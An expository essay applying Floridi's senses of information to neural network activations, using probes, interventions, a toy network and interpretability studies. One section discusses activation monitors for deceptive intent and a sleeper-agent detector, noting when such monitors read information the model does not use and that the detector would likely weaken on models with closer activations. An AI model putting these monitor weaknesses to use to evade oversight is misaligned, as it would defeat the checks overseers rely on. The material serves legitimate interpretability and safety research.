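# Floridi's senses of information and the difference between what a neural network's internal states represent and what they are used for

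## What are a model's internal states, and what does it mean to say they represent something?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of calculations, each of which produces a list of numbers. These lists are the network's internal states. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, make two kinds of claim about them. One is that a state represents some property of the input or of the world, such as the language of a sentence or the truth of a statement. The other is that the network uses the state to do something, such as choose the next word. Either claim can be true without the other, yet researchers often treat a single experiment as evidence for both. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, distinguishes information about something, as something, for something and in something, and his distinctions offer one way to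 keep the two claims separate.

### Layers, activations and directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good one continues with "Austin". It first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B).

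Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the list at the final "is" can pick up information from "Dallas" and "capital". The other part, a multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's list separately. Both parts add their results to the existing list, so the list at layer 30 is the starting list plus everything the first 30 layers have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

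An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. (More precisely, the network computes one list per token, and the last token's list matters most for predicting the next word.) Just as three numbers specify a point in a room, an activation with several thousand numbers specifies a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives how far the activation extends along the direction. For example, the activation (3, 1, 2) and the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) give 0 + 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2.

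Researchers often read this number as the strength of a property, so a large value along a "Texas" direction would count as a strong Texas signal. This reading depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation that holds for some properties and fails for others. Single entries in the list are usually a worse guide than directions, because one entry often responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

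### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might reach "Austin" by first identifying Texas, or it might associate the two cities directly, since many sentences in its training text mention both.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, while leaving the network unchanged. Here they might collect activations from hundreds of sentences about Houston, El Paso, Oakland and Fresno, label each one "Texas" or "not Texas", and fit the classifier to the labels. If it does well on new sentences, the property is decodable, meaning that probes of that type can predict it from the activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) points out that the network and the probe learn separately, and that the probe's score doesn't show whether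 the network uses the property. For example, a probe could decode "Texas" from a model's activations even if the model went directly from Dallas to Austin without using that information.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not need someone to choose the property in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, where each feature is a direction with a strength. It is trained to reconstruct the activation closely while using few features at once. People then look at the texts on which a feature is active, guess what it represents, and give it a name such as "Texas".

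In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation during a run and observes the downstream effects. Steering is a common intervention in which the researcher adds a direction to the activation, at a chosen strength, to alter the model's behaviour.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran interventions on the Dallas sentence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They first used a 30-million-feature relative of the sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that seemed to stand for Dallas, for Texas and for the act of naming a capital. Suppressing the Dallas group made the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the group for naming a capital made it output words that were not capitals. When they suppressed the Texas group and switched on the California group, taken from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model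 output "Sacramento".

That last result is much better evidence of a working Texas step than any probe could give, because the answer changed with the substitution. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut alongside the two-step path, so Texas is not the only route to the answer. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the Dallas sentence is one of these.

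### What a fuel gauge represents and what it does

In the Dallas case, representing Texas and using that representation seem to occur together. The difference between them is easier to see in a car's fuel gauge.

In a car's fuel gauge, a float in the tank moves a needle on the dashboard. When the needle rests on E, the gauge represents the tank as empty. A state's representational content is what the state presents as being the case, here that the tank is empty, so the state can be right or wrong. If the float sticks at the bottom, the needle may rest on E when the tank is full, and then the gauge is wrong.

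Suppose that in some cars a wire connects the fuel gauge to a switch that stops the engine before the fuel pump runs dry, and other cars have no such wire. The needle on E means the same in both, but it has a different functional role (what causes a state and what that state causes within the system). In a car with the wire, a stuck float can make the needle read E when the tank is full, and this false reading stops the engine just as a true one would.

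Suppose another car has a cut-off switch that responds to a pressure sensor in the fuel line, and its fuel gauge isn't connected to the switch. Someone watching the needle can predict very well when the engine will stop, because the fuel level drives both the needle and the pressure. But cutting the gauge's cable doesn't change when the engine stops. An activation is like that needle if a probe can accurately read information from it but it has no influence on the model's output.

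Correlation doesn't settle what a state represents, let alone what it is used for, because a representation can be wrong, whereas a correlation can only be strong or weak. If the fuel gauge's needle were fitted backwards, it would point to F when the tank was empty. Its position would carry as much information about the fuel as before, and a mechanic who knew of the fault could still read off the level, yet every reading away from the midpoint would be wrong. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several sciences talk about representation, makes the same point with glasses that flip the wearer's view. The visual system still carries the same information about where things are, but the wearer reaches to the wrong side.

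Correlation also doesn't determine what a state represents. The position of a fuel gauge's needle correlates with the fuel level, but also with the distance driven since the last fill-up and, slightly, with the weight of the car. We say the gauge represents fuel because a manufacturer built it for that purpose and labeled the dial. Nobody labeled a language model's internal states in this way, and what else could determine what they represent is a hard question.

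Scientists have not settled on one answer. Baker and colleagues sort existing usage into three levels:

- At the first, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so that heart rate represents excitement.
- At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or come in a format that a later stage could exploit. Object identity is present in the signal leaving the retina, for instance, but a simple decoder cannot get at it.
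- The third level asks for actual use, meaning a causal effect on what happens downstream.

They regard each level as suited to different research and do not rank the levels. Machine learning papers often work at the first level, where any activation represents the input that produced it.

Some philosophers would object to separating content from role so cleanly. Harding's 2023 paper on language processing sets three conditions for activations to represent a property: they carry information about it, the model uses that information in its task, and they can misrepresent it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts these conditions, which make use a requirement for representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a small network that treats two different inputs as the same and outputs the wrong label,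 and finds it natural to call this a misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions on information and use but drops the one on misrepresentation, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. Even if Harding is right, content and role remain distinct, because the requirement that a state be used does not determine what it represents.

### "Encodes", "contains", "represents", "uses"

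Research papers rarely spell this out. They report that a model "encodes" sentiment, that a layer "contains" syntax, that a direction "represents" honesty, or that the model "uses" a feature to decide. A reader could take these verbs to mean the same thing, and writers sometimes seem to use them that way.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often papers word their claims more strongly than their methods support. They sorted methods and verbs along the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its lowest rung concerns association (does A go with B?), the middle one intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top one counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). They placed probing on the lowest rung, along with "is decodable from" and "predicts", and interventions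 on the middle rung, with "mediates" and "causally affects". The top rung holds "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "uses X to do Y". Across 50 papers, 53.5 percent of the 185 claims they could score used wording from a higher rung than the method behind them.

I would not lean on the exact figure, but the pattern is plausible.

Language models did the annotating, and a second pass by the same model with a fixed prompt gave 41.9 percent. Joshi and colleagues also stress that they measured wording, which is weak evidence of whether the findings are sound.

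Even researchers who scrutinize the wording of claims about models disagree about what "encodes" means, though they agree about what a probing experiment shows. Barez and colleagues say that a probe can legitimately establish that "P is encoded" but not that "the model uses P". Joshi and colleagues say that moving from a probe result to "encodes" overstates the evidence by two rungs on the ladder they use to rank claims.

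The ladder also leaves out evidence that may be needed to show that a state represents something, because it ranks only evidence about causes and treats "represents" as the strongest causal claim. If the fuel gauge reads empty when the tank is full, a complete wiring diagram of the car, including every counterfactual, would not obviously show that the reading is an error. The gauge's history or purpose might show this, but that is a different kind of evidence from another intervention.

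### What a monitor reads

The difference matters in practice because developers have begun to use probes to monitor a running model's activations for properties such as deceptive intent. A probe may detect information that does not affect the model's behavior.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) found a case in Llama-3.3-70B where information was easiest to read at an earlier layer than those where changing it affected the output. They had the model play both speakers in 28 dialogues about planning research. The characters ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. A probe identified the partner's level of expertise most accurately at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.79 against 0.25 for guessing. Okamoto and Sarti then took two dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference between their activations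 at various layers. They measured the effect on a reading at the last layer, from 0 for no effect to 1 for full effect. The effect was 0.01 when they made the change at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. At layer 40 it exceeded 0.90, but the probe did little better than chance there.

The last-layer reading itself came from a probe, which makes it somewhat less reliable because probes did poorly in late layers. The effect on the output is better evidence. Changes at late layers replaced about one in three of the five most likely next tokens, while changes at layer 8 replaced almost none. These results come from one model and a small synthetic set of conversations. Still, a developer who placed a monitor where the probe scored best would have put it at layer 8.

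A model's activations can carry the correct answer even when the model outputs a wrong one. On one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9 percent of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2 percent expected by chance. A monitor that treated the probe's reading as the model's answer would have been wrong on most of those trials. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares what a probe reads with what the model uses. It breaks activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranks them by their weight in a probe and by their effect on the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many features that weighed heavily in the probe had little effect on the choice, though some were important to both.

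Such monitors can still be useful, just as a smoke alarm is useful without detecting the cause of a fire. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular year. The detector was a single direction in the model's activations, derived from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99 percent on a measure where chance is 50. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to a gap between the two sets of activations that was large enough to show up along many directions. If so, the detector's success depended more on the size of the gap than on the meaning of "dangerous", and it would probably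 work much less well on a model whose two sets of activations were closer together.

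## What did Floridi distinguish, and where does the list of four senses come from?

When Floridi sets out the main meanings of "information" in his own work, he distinguishes three: information about, as and for something. The list of four senses usually attributed to him adds information in something. This fourth sense was on Wikipedia by 2006 without a source, and its origin is unclear.

### Information as, about and for reality

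Floridi (2004), in *Open Problems in the Philosophy of Information*, set out eighteen problems for philosophers of information to work on. The first, and in his view the hardest, is what information is. He proposes three perspectives on it:

- Information *as* reality consists of such things as patterns of physical signals, which are neither true nor false.
- Information *about* reality is semantic information, which can be true or false.
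- Information *for* reality is instruction, and his example is genetic information.

Floridi draws this distinction in a single sentence. The definitions come from his other writing, where he usually introduces them with a story about a car that won't start.

Floridi tells it roughly as follows in *Information*, an encyclopedia entry from about the same time. A driver turns the key, but the engine is silent and the red low-battery light is flashing. He rings a garage and says that the battery is flat because his wife left the lights on. In fact, he left them on himself and is too ashamed to admit it. The mechanic tells him that the car's manual explains how to start the engine with jump leads. The driver gets some from a neighbour, follows the instructions, and gets to the office.

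Floridi finds three kinds of information in the story. The flashing light is environmental information, the sentence "the battery is flat" is semantic information, and the manual provides instructional information. These closely match the three perspectives (information as, about and for reality). The 2004 article gives "ecological information" as another name for information as reality.

The light is also involved in all three. Floridi writes that the driver translates the flashing into the semantic information that the battery is flat and the instructional information that it needs charging or replacing.

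### Environmental information

Floridi defines environmental information using two systems, a and b, coupled so that a being in state F correlates with b being in state G. When a is in state F, it carries, for an observer, the information that b is in state G. In the car example, a is the light, F is flashing, b is the battery and G is flat. The correlation usually follows some law, and may be engineered, as with the light, or natural, as with litmus, which turns red in acid.

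This definition doesn't require the light to have an effect, and a fuel gauge with no wire to the cut-off switch would satisfy it too. The definition doesn't require meaning either. Floridi's examples are a sunflower, an amoeba and a photocell, which can all make practical use of environmental information without processing anything meaningful.

The observer is harder to identify in those examples. Floridi keeps the observer in an archived version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, where he calls it an "information agent". But nobody has to watch a photocell for it to switch on a street lamp. Either the lamp's circuit counts as an agent, or the definition requires only that someone could learn about b from a. The second reading fits his example of tree rings better, since the rings correlate with a tree's age before anyone cuts it down.

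How much information a signal carries is a separate matter. The mathematician Claude Shannon's theory of communication, from 1948, measures it by how improbable the signal is. A signal with probability P carries −log₂ P bits. If a battery light is flashing on one morning in 64, finding it flashing gives 6 bits, and finding it dark gives about 0.02. Shannon's H is the average over all possible signals, each weighted by its probability:

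H = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ

For this light, H is about 0.12 bits per morning. H would be the same if the light were wired to the windscreen washer and flashed equally often. This is why Floridi thinks "data communication" would be a better name for the subject than "information theory".

### Semantic content and instructions

Floridi builds semantic information out of data, and a datum is simply a difference, such as a black dot on a white page. (The page is as much a part of the datum as the dot.) Under what he calls the General Definition of Information, something is information in the sense of semantic content if it meets three conditions:

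1. It consists of one or more data.
2. The data are well-formed, meaning that they follow the rules of the language, code or system in question.
3. The well-formed data are meaningful in that system.

The definition covers pictures as well as sentences. In the car manual, a drawing of two cars side by side is well-formed, and the driver can recognise the batteries in it.

The third condition assumes meaning without explaining it. In a longer chapter, also titled *Information*, in the *Blackwell Guide to the Philosophy of Computing and Information*, Floridi says that explaining how data come to have a meaning is one of the hardest problems in semantics. He sets that problem aside and claims only that data can have a meaning when nobody understands them, as Egyptian hieroglyphs did before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone. This problem is the one that most needs an answer for a neural network's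 activations.

Instructional information is meant to help bring about a situation rather than describe one. "The battery is flat" is a description, whereas the manual is supposed to help get the engine running. An instruction can be a plain sequence (do this, then that) or conditional (if this is so, do that). Floridi also counts musical scores and computer programs as instructional. His test is whether it makes sense to ask if something is true, which it doesn't for an instruction such as "only use batteries with the same rated voltage".

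The manual contains instructions even while it lies unopened in the glove compartment, so information can be for something without being used or having any effect.

Floridi uses "semantic content" slightly more narrowly in the encyclopedia entry than in *Philosophical Conceptions of Information* (Floridi, 2009). In the entry, semantic content describes the world, and instructional information is a separate type with "a semantic side". The 2009 text divides semantic content into two varieties, factual and instructional. The narrower use is more convenient for comparing content with role because it limits semantic content to descriptions of a situation, which can be true or false.

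### Does information have to be true?

The General Definition allows false information. Floridi thinks this is a mistake for factual information, and in the Blackwell chapter he adds a fourth condition, that the data be truthful. On this view, "my wife left the lights on" is semantic content but not information. It is misinformation, and since the driver knows it is false, it is also disinformation.

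One of Floridi's arguments that false information is not information relies on how the word "false" is used. *How to account for information* compares false information to a false friend, who is no friend at all. Floridi also quotes the philosopher Fred Dretske, who wrote that false information is no more a kind of information than rubber ducks are a kind of duck. This is weak support, because a false statement is still a statement, so "false" does not always work that way.

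Floridi also argues that if false content counted as information, people could become more and more informed about something whether or not what they heard was true, and nothing could cancel false information once they had it. Tautologies would also count as factual information.

The difficulty is sharpest in a theory Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap published in the early 1950s. They measured a sentence's content as one minus its probability, so less probable sentences have more content. A contradiction has probability 0 and gets the highest possible score, 1. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result, remarking that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true".

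Floridi instead scores a sentence by its distance d from the actual situation, with informativeness equal to 1 − d². Suppose exactly three guests will come to dinner. "Three guests will come" has distance 0 and scores 1. "Some guests will come" is true but vaguer, and with an assumed distance of 0.25 it scores about 0.94. "Guests may or may not come" has distance 1 and scores 0. He gives false statements negative distances, with contradictions at −1, so a contradiction also scores 0.

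Other philosophers reject the truth requirement. In *Filozofia informacji Luciano Floridiego (ekspozycja nieformalno-logiczna)*, a Polish survey of Floridi's philosophy, Dąbrowski (2015) objects that fictional statements and statements about the future may carry some information without having a truth value.

The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives an example of a false statement that is more informative than a true one. For a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend, the false statement "201 people will attend" is more informative than the true statement "Between 100 and 200 people will attend." Floridi can agree, because he separates how informative a statement is from whether it is information. This lets him keep the requirement that information be true, but it also makes the requirement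 look more like a decision about how to use the word "information."

This makes little difference to representational content, which has to allow for error. In Floridi's terms, the false reading of a stuck fuel gauge has semantic content and is misinformation. Representational content therefore corresponds to his semantic content rather than to his semantic information, which must be true.

The story also shows that a statement's truth doesn't determine its usefulness. The driver's lie about his wife does no harm, because the mechanic still gives him the right advice. If the driver had said only that the car was out of order, he would have told the truth but probably learned nothing.

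### Levels of abstraction

Floridi holds that people can get information from data only at some level of abstraction, which is the set of observables they use to describe a system. Dąbrowski explains that each observable is a variable with a specified range of values and a statement of which feature of the system it stands for.

Floridi's example is a motion detector. Older detectors had one variable, movement, so a swinging branch could set off the alarm. Newer ones have two, movement and infrared radiation, and sound the alarm only when both are present. Both kinds of detector register a car leaving the house. Only the older kind registers the branch, and neither registers a stone lying in the garden.

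Several levels of description can suit the same object. A driver describes a car battery as what supplies the car with electricity, an engineer as six cells of about 2.1 volts each, and an economist as something that costs 50 to 100 dollars and should last five years or more. Floridi does not assume that the battery itself has layers corresponding to these descriptions. So a claim that one thing carries information about another is incomplete until someone specifies the variables used to describe each.

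### Where "information in something" comes from

By 2006 Wikipedia's *Philosophy of information* listed the four senses and attributed them to Floridi as four "mutually compatible phenomena" that people commonly call information. The article gave no source for the list, but it credited the Stanford Encyclopedia for the paragraphs just before it, so a reader could easily assume the list came from there too. The wording has hardly changed since, but the attribution to Floridi now has a "citation needed" tag.

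Dąbrowski gives the same four senses with nearly the same examples, also without a reference. His next sentence, about whether all concepts of information reduce to one, has a footnote to the Blackwell volume. Floridi's chapter in that volume discusses that question but doesn't contain the list. Dąbrowski may have relied on Wikipedia or on a source that both used, so his article is poor evidence that the list is Floridi's.

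The closest wording in the Blackwell chapter is a remark that for Baudrillard, Foucault, Derrida and others, information "is not in, from or about reality". Floridi rejects this view, and he does not define a sense called "in". The chapter ends with a list of concepts he had no room to discuss, which includes instructional, environmental and biological information as separate items.

"In" is also missing from the surveys of the meanings of "information" at the start of both *Philosophical Conceptions of Information* and the archived Stanford entry. The list could still come from the entry's first version (2005), a lecture, or another text.

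Floridi (2007), in *What is Bioinformation?*, a set of slides for a symposium in Japan, comes closer to the wording of the list. One slide has the phrase "information about/as something". But he names three "main dimensions" of information, the same three as in 2004, and "in" is not among them. The examples moved around between these sources:

| Sense | Floridi, 2004 | Floridi, 2007 | Wikipedia, 2006 |
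|---|---|---|---|
| As | patterns of physical signals | patterns, fingerprints, tree rings | DNA, fingerprints |
| About | semantic information | information with "an epistemic value" | a train timetable |
| For | instruction, such as genetic information | a command, an algorithm, a recipe | algorithms, instructions |
| In | | | a pattern or a constraint |

Floridi uses patterns as his example of information *as* reality in both 2004 and 2007. He also writes that environmental information may consist of patterns of correlated data, which he calls "constraining affordances" because they allow some conclusions and resist others. The list's "a pattern or a constraint" looks like a shortened version of this. If so, whoever drew up the list made a fourth sense out of part of information *as* reality.

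The extra sense can still be useful because something can have a pattern without correlating with anything else. A light that flashes once a second, for example, has a pattern even if it is wired to nothing. "Information in" is a reasonable name for this kind of structure, whatever the structure means or does, as long as nobody treats the name as a term Floridi defined.

### What kind of information is DNA?

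The list gives DNA as an example of information "as" something, but the 2004 article gives genetic information as an example of information "for" something. In the 2007 slides, Floridi introduces genes under "as" and then describes them as instructions, though he has just given commands and recipes as examples of "for".

Floridi argues that genes are themselves instructions, and do not contain instructions as an envelope contains a letter. He says a theory of semantic information doesn't fit genes because they have no meanings or truth values, and Shannon's theory doesn't fit because it leaves out the notion of an instruction. He compares genes to a password, which sends no information to the system and either works or doesn't, and to the words "I promise to come at 6", which make a promise rather than describe one.

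This partly explains the double classification. In the slides, "as" concerns what a thing is in itself, which may be an instruction, and Floridi contrasts this with being about a subject. Medical information is about medical facts, whereas digital information is digital in itself, not about something digital. Military information can be both. "Genetic information" is similarly ambiguous because it can mean facts about someone's genes or the genes themselves.

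But "as" now covers two different cases. Tree rings are information because an observer can work out the tree's age from them. Genes, on Floridi's account, are information because of how they work in a cell, whether or not anyone could learn something from them. He acknowledges in the slides that it is controversial whether biological processes are informational in themselves or can merely be described in informational terms. In the 2004 article he had warned against inferring the first claim from the second, since nearly anything can be described that way.

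DNA can be information in more than one sense. The sequence of its bases is a pattern in the molecule. A sample from a crime scene carries environmental information because, like a fingerprint, it correlates with whoever left it there. In a living cell, the same sequence guides how proteins are made. The laboratory report that names a suspect is a description that can be true or false, but the DNA itself is not one in any of these three roles.

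## How would the four senses apply to an activation?

Floridi's examples are batteries, manuals and genes, and nobody seems to have published an application of the four senses to a neural network's activations. This section therefore reconstructs how the senses would apply, treating each as a possible claim about an activation, with its own kind of evidence. A network small enough to check by hand makes the differences easier to see.

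The network has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its hidden layer has two units. The first copies a and the second copies b, so the activation is h = (a, b). The output y copies the first unit, so y = a, and nothing later in the network uses the second unit. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0, the activation is (1, 0) and the output is 1.

### When the inputs are independent

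To say that there is information *in* the activations is to say that they have some structure, whatever it may mean or do. Someone could look for it in a long list of activations without seeing the inputs or outputs. If a and b are independent, the list contains (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) equally often, each with probability 1/4. Shannon's formula gives:

H(h) = 4 × ¼ × log₂ 4 = 2 bits

Floridi gets the same figure, two bits, for a pair of fair coins. It is the maximum for two binary units, so the list has no pattern beyond every number being 0 or 1. Any further pattern would bring the entropy below that maximum, so entropy is a poor measure of how much information is "in" an activation in this sense.

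Information *as* means here that the activation correlates with some property, and researchers usually test this with a probe. A probe that reads the second unit always predicts b correctly.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(b; h) = H(b) − H(b | h)

H(b), the entropy of b, is 1 bit for a fair coin. H(b | h), the entropy that remains once someone knows the activation h, is 0 here. So the activation carries 1 bit about b, the most it could carry. The first unit alone carries 0 bits about b, so a probe that reads only that unit is right half the time.

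A probe can miss information that the activations contain. Suppose we rewired the second unit to be 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. The two units together would still determine b, so the mutual information would still be 1 bit. But a linear probe, which adds up weighted units and compares the total with a threshold, could get b right at most three times in four. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its contents only for people who have the key. Floridi's definition of environmental information mentions an observer, and for activations it matters a good deal who or what that observer is.

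An activation counts as information *for* if it contributes to later processing or to the output, which can be tested by intervening on the activation. In the original network, flipping the first unit always changes y, but flipping the second never does. The network therefore doesn't use b, even though b is perfectly decodable. As *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, a system can have high mutual information with a variable even if none of its states represents that variable in a way that guides what the system does.

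Language models can show a similar gap, though it is harder to interpret. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) disturbed the activations of open language models called OLMo while the models processed short lists of sentences. A linear probe could recover the location of the disturbance even when the model's own answer about it was wrong. The model may not have used that information, or may have used it badly.

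This use of "for" is narrower than Floridi's because an activation counts only if it has an effect, whereas his car manual counts even when unopened. It is also broader, because something can have an effect without being an instruction. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of using a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk. The map affects the puddle, but the street plan printed on it is irrelevant. An intervention shows that a state matters, but further work is needed to show that it matters because of the information it carries.

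### When the inputs usually agree

Now suppose a and b have the same value 90 percent of the time. Each is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the wiring stays the same.

| a | b | Probability | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | (1, 1) | 1 |

A probe that reads only the first unit can now predict b with 90 percent accuracy, just by guessing that b equals a. Once someone knows the first unit, the uncertainty left about b is:

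H(b | first unit) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

So the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. An accuracy of 90 percent therefore corresponds to only about half of the information needed to determine b.

The activations also have a pattern now. Their entropy has fallen from 2 bits to 1.469, which is 1 bit for the first unit plus the 0.469 bits that remain for the second. Someone with only the list of activations could use this pattern to store it more compactly. Floridi's archived entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a code that gives shorter labels to more common messages. With one digit for (0, 0), two for (1, 1) and three for each of the others, the average length is 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.65 digits, compared with 2 for a code that ignores the pattern. But the list would look the same if the units tended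 to match each other and had no connection to any input.

The correlation can also mislead a careless reader into concluding that the network uses b, although y depends only on a. The first unit predicts b with 90 percent accuracy, and flipping it always changes the output. Both results are correct, but neither the probe nor the intervention shows that the unit drives the output *because* it correlates with b. The probe shows that the unit correlates with b, and the intervention shows that it drives the output.

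Any theory of content that treats information and use as separate conditions can run into the same problem. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that information concerns what lies upstream of a state, that use concerns what lies downstream, and that theories increasingly appeal to both. The first unit meets both conditions for b, because it carries information about b and the network uses the unit. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding avoids the problem by requiring that the system use that very information. The first unit fails this requirement because the network doesn't use its information about b.

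The mistake is easy to find in a network this small. Flipping the second unit, which is a perfect copy of b, doesn't change y. Switching the input b while holding a fixed doesn't change y either. In the 10 percent of cases where a and b differ, y always matches a. These checks are much harder in a language model, because a researcher who has thought only of b doesn't know that there is an a to hold fixed.

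Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) discuss a realistic version of this problem in *Beyond Decodability*. Many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe that seems to detect nouns and verbs may be detecting particular words. They therefore reverse the probe. They predict the activations from a set of known properties, then remove one property at a time to see how much worse the prediction gets.

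This method correctly finds that the first unit depends on a and that b adds nothing. The prediction is perfect given both a and b, and it stays perfect without b. Without a, the best prediction is 0.9 when b is 1 and 0.1 when b is 0. The average squared error is then 0.09, which leaves 36 percent of a fair bit's variance of 0.25 unexplained. In the text and speech models that Shen and colleagues tested, syntactic properties and word identity each contributed something that the other did not explain, so the syntactic information was more than a by-product of the words.

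The reversed probe still doesn't show whether or how the network uses a unit. For the second unit, it would correctly pick out b, although that unit has no effect on the output. The second unit also predicts the output with 90 percent accuracy, so someone who watched it alongside y could easily mistake it for a cause.

### A unit that can be wrong

An activation has information *about* something, in the sense that matters here, only if it could be wrong. In *Trends in the Philosophy of Information*, Floridi separates the question of how one thing can carry information about another from that of "aboutness", which he says involves meaning, reference and truth. The everyday phrase "carries information about" doesn't distinguish the two. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) similarly distinguishes a representation, which may be false, from information, which is whatever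 one can learn from a thing's causal history.

Mutual information is also symmetric, as *Representation in large language models* notes. The first unit carries 0.531 bits about b, and b carries 0.531 bits about the first unit, but we wouldn't say that the input represents the unit.

So far, the first unit has always matched a. Suppose that it now miscopies a in 5 percent of cases, at random, and that the output still copies the unit. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses the same model for a faulty disk drive that flips each bit with probability f. Here f is 0.05, and the mutual information between a and the unit falls from 1 bit to:

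1 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits

The noise makes the activations both less predictable and less informative about the inputs. It lowers the share of cases in which a and b match from 90 percent to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86 percent, which raises the entropy of the activations from 1.47 to 1.58 bits. But 0.286 bits of that entropy comes from the noise, so the activations carry only about 1.30 bits about the inputs, down from 1.47.

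When a is 0 and the unit is 1, the output is also 1. This is the simplest candidate for an error in the network, because the unit seems to represent a as 1 when a is 0.

It is only a candidate, because someone could insist that the unit represents something more complicated, namely that either a is 1 and the copying worked, or a is 0 and the copying failed. The unit is 1 in exactly those cases, so on this reading it is never wrong. Baker and colleagues describe the same difficulty with people who see faces in electric outlets. If a brain area responds in the same way to faces and outlets, correlation alone suggests that it represents "a face or something that looks like one", so responding to an outlet is not a mistake. It is a mistake only if we assume that the area has a job, such as recognising other people.

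Harding also relies on a task. Harding divides a network into an upstream part that produces an activation and a downstream part that turns it into an output. An activation misrepresents an input if it leads the downstream part to treat that input as having a property it lacks. For example, Harding imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may have treated "waltzes" as a verb, but this explanation makes sense only if an activation can be wrong about a word.

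In the toy network, the first unit's error rate depends on the task. If the task is to report a, the unit is wrong 5 percent of the time. If the task is to report b, and the unit learned to copy a during training because a was a good enough substitute, it is wrong 14 percent of the time. In about two thirds of those cases, it has copied a correctly. Every probe and intervention on this network gives the same result whichever task we assume, so the evidence for "in", "as" and "for" does not establish what the unit is about.

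### "a is 1" or "output 1"

Even if the task is to report a, we could read a value of 1 in the first unit as a description, "a is 1", or as an instruction, "output 1". Floridi's driver likewise read the flashing light both ways.

Philosophers call these two kinds of state thetic and telic. A thetic state, such as a belief, is supposed to fit the world, and a telic state, such as a desire, is supposed to make the world fit it. *Representation in large language models* covers only thetic states, but allows that the distinction might plausibly apply to simple internal states as well as to beliefs and desires.

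We classify the network's faults differently depending on whether we read the unit as a description or an instruction. Suppose a is 0, the unit miscopies it as 1, and the output is 1. The unit is false if we read it as a description. If we read it as an instruction, it was the wrong one, but the network carried it out. Now suppose the fault comes after the unit, so that a is 1, the unit is 1 and the output is 0. The description is true, but the network failed to carry out the instruction.

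Both readings can account for everything the network does. The unit has one cause and one effect, and the reading "a is 1" names the cause while "output 1" names the effect. On either reading, a probe finds the same correlation and flipping the unit changes the output. This network therefore provides no evidence for one reading over the other, though a larger network, in which several later parts use the same unit for different purposes, might.

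The claims and their tests are as follows:

| Sense | Claim about the activation | Test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | The activations have a pattern | Look for structure without using labels | Whether the pattern corresponds to anything or has any effect |
| As | It correlates with a property | Train a probe to predict the property | Whether the probe is picking up a related property, and whether the network uses either |
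| For | It helps bring about later processing or output | Change it and observe what happens downstream | Which of the properties it correlates with matters, and whether it is an instruction |
| About | It presents something as being so, and can be wrong | Look for mismatches that lead later parts to treat the input as something it isn't | Why a mismatch counts as an error, and whether the state is a description |

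## What does a successful probe show?

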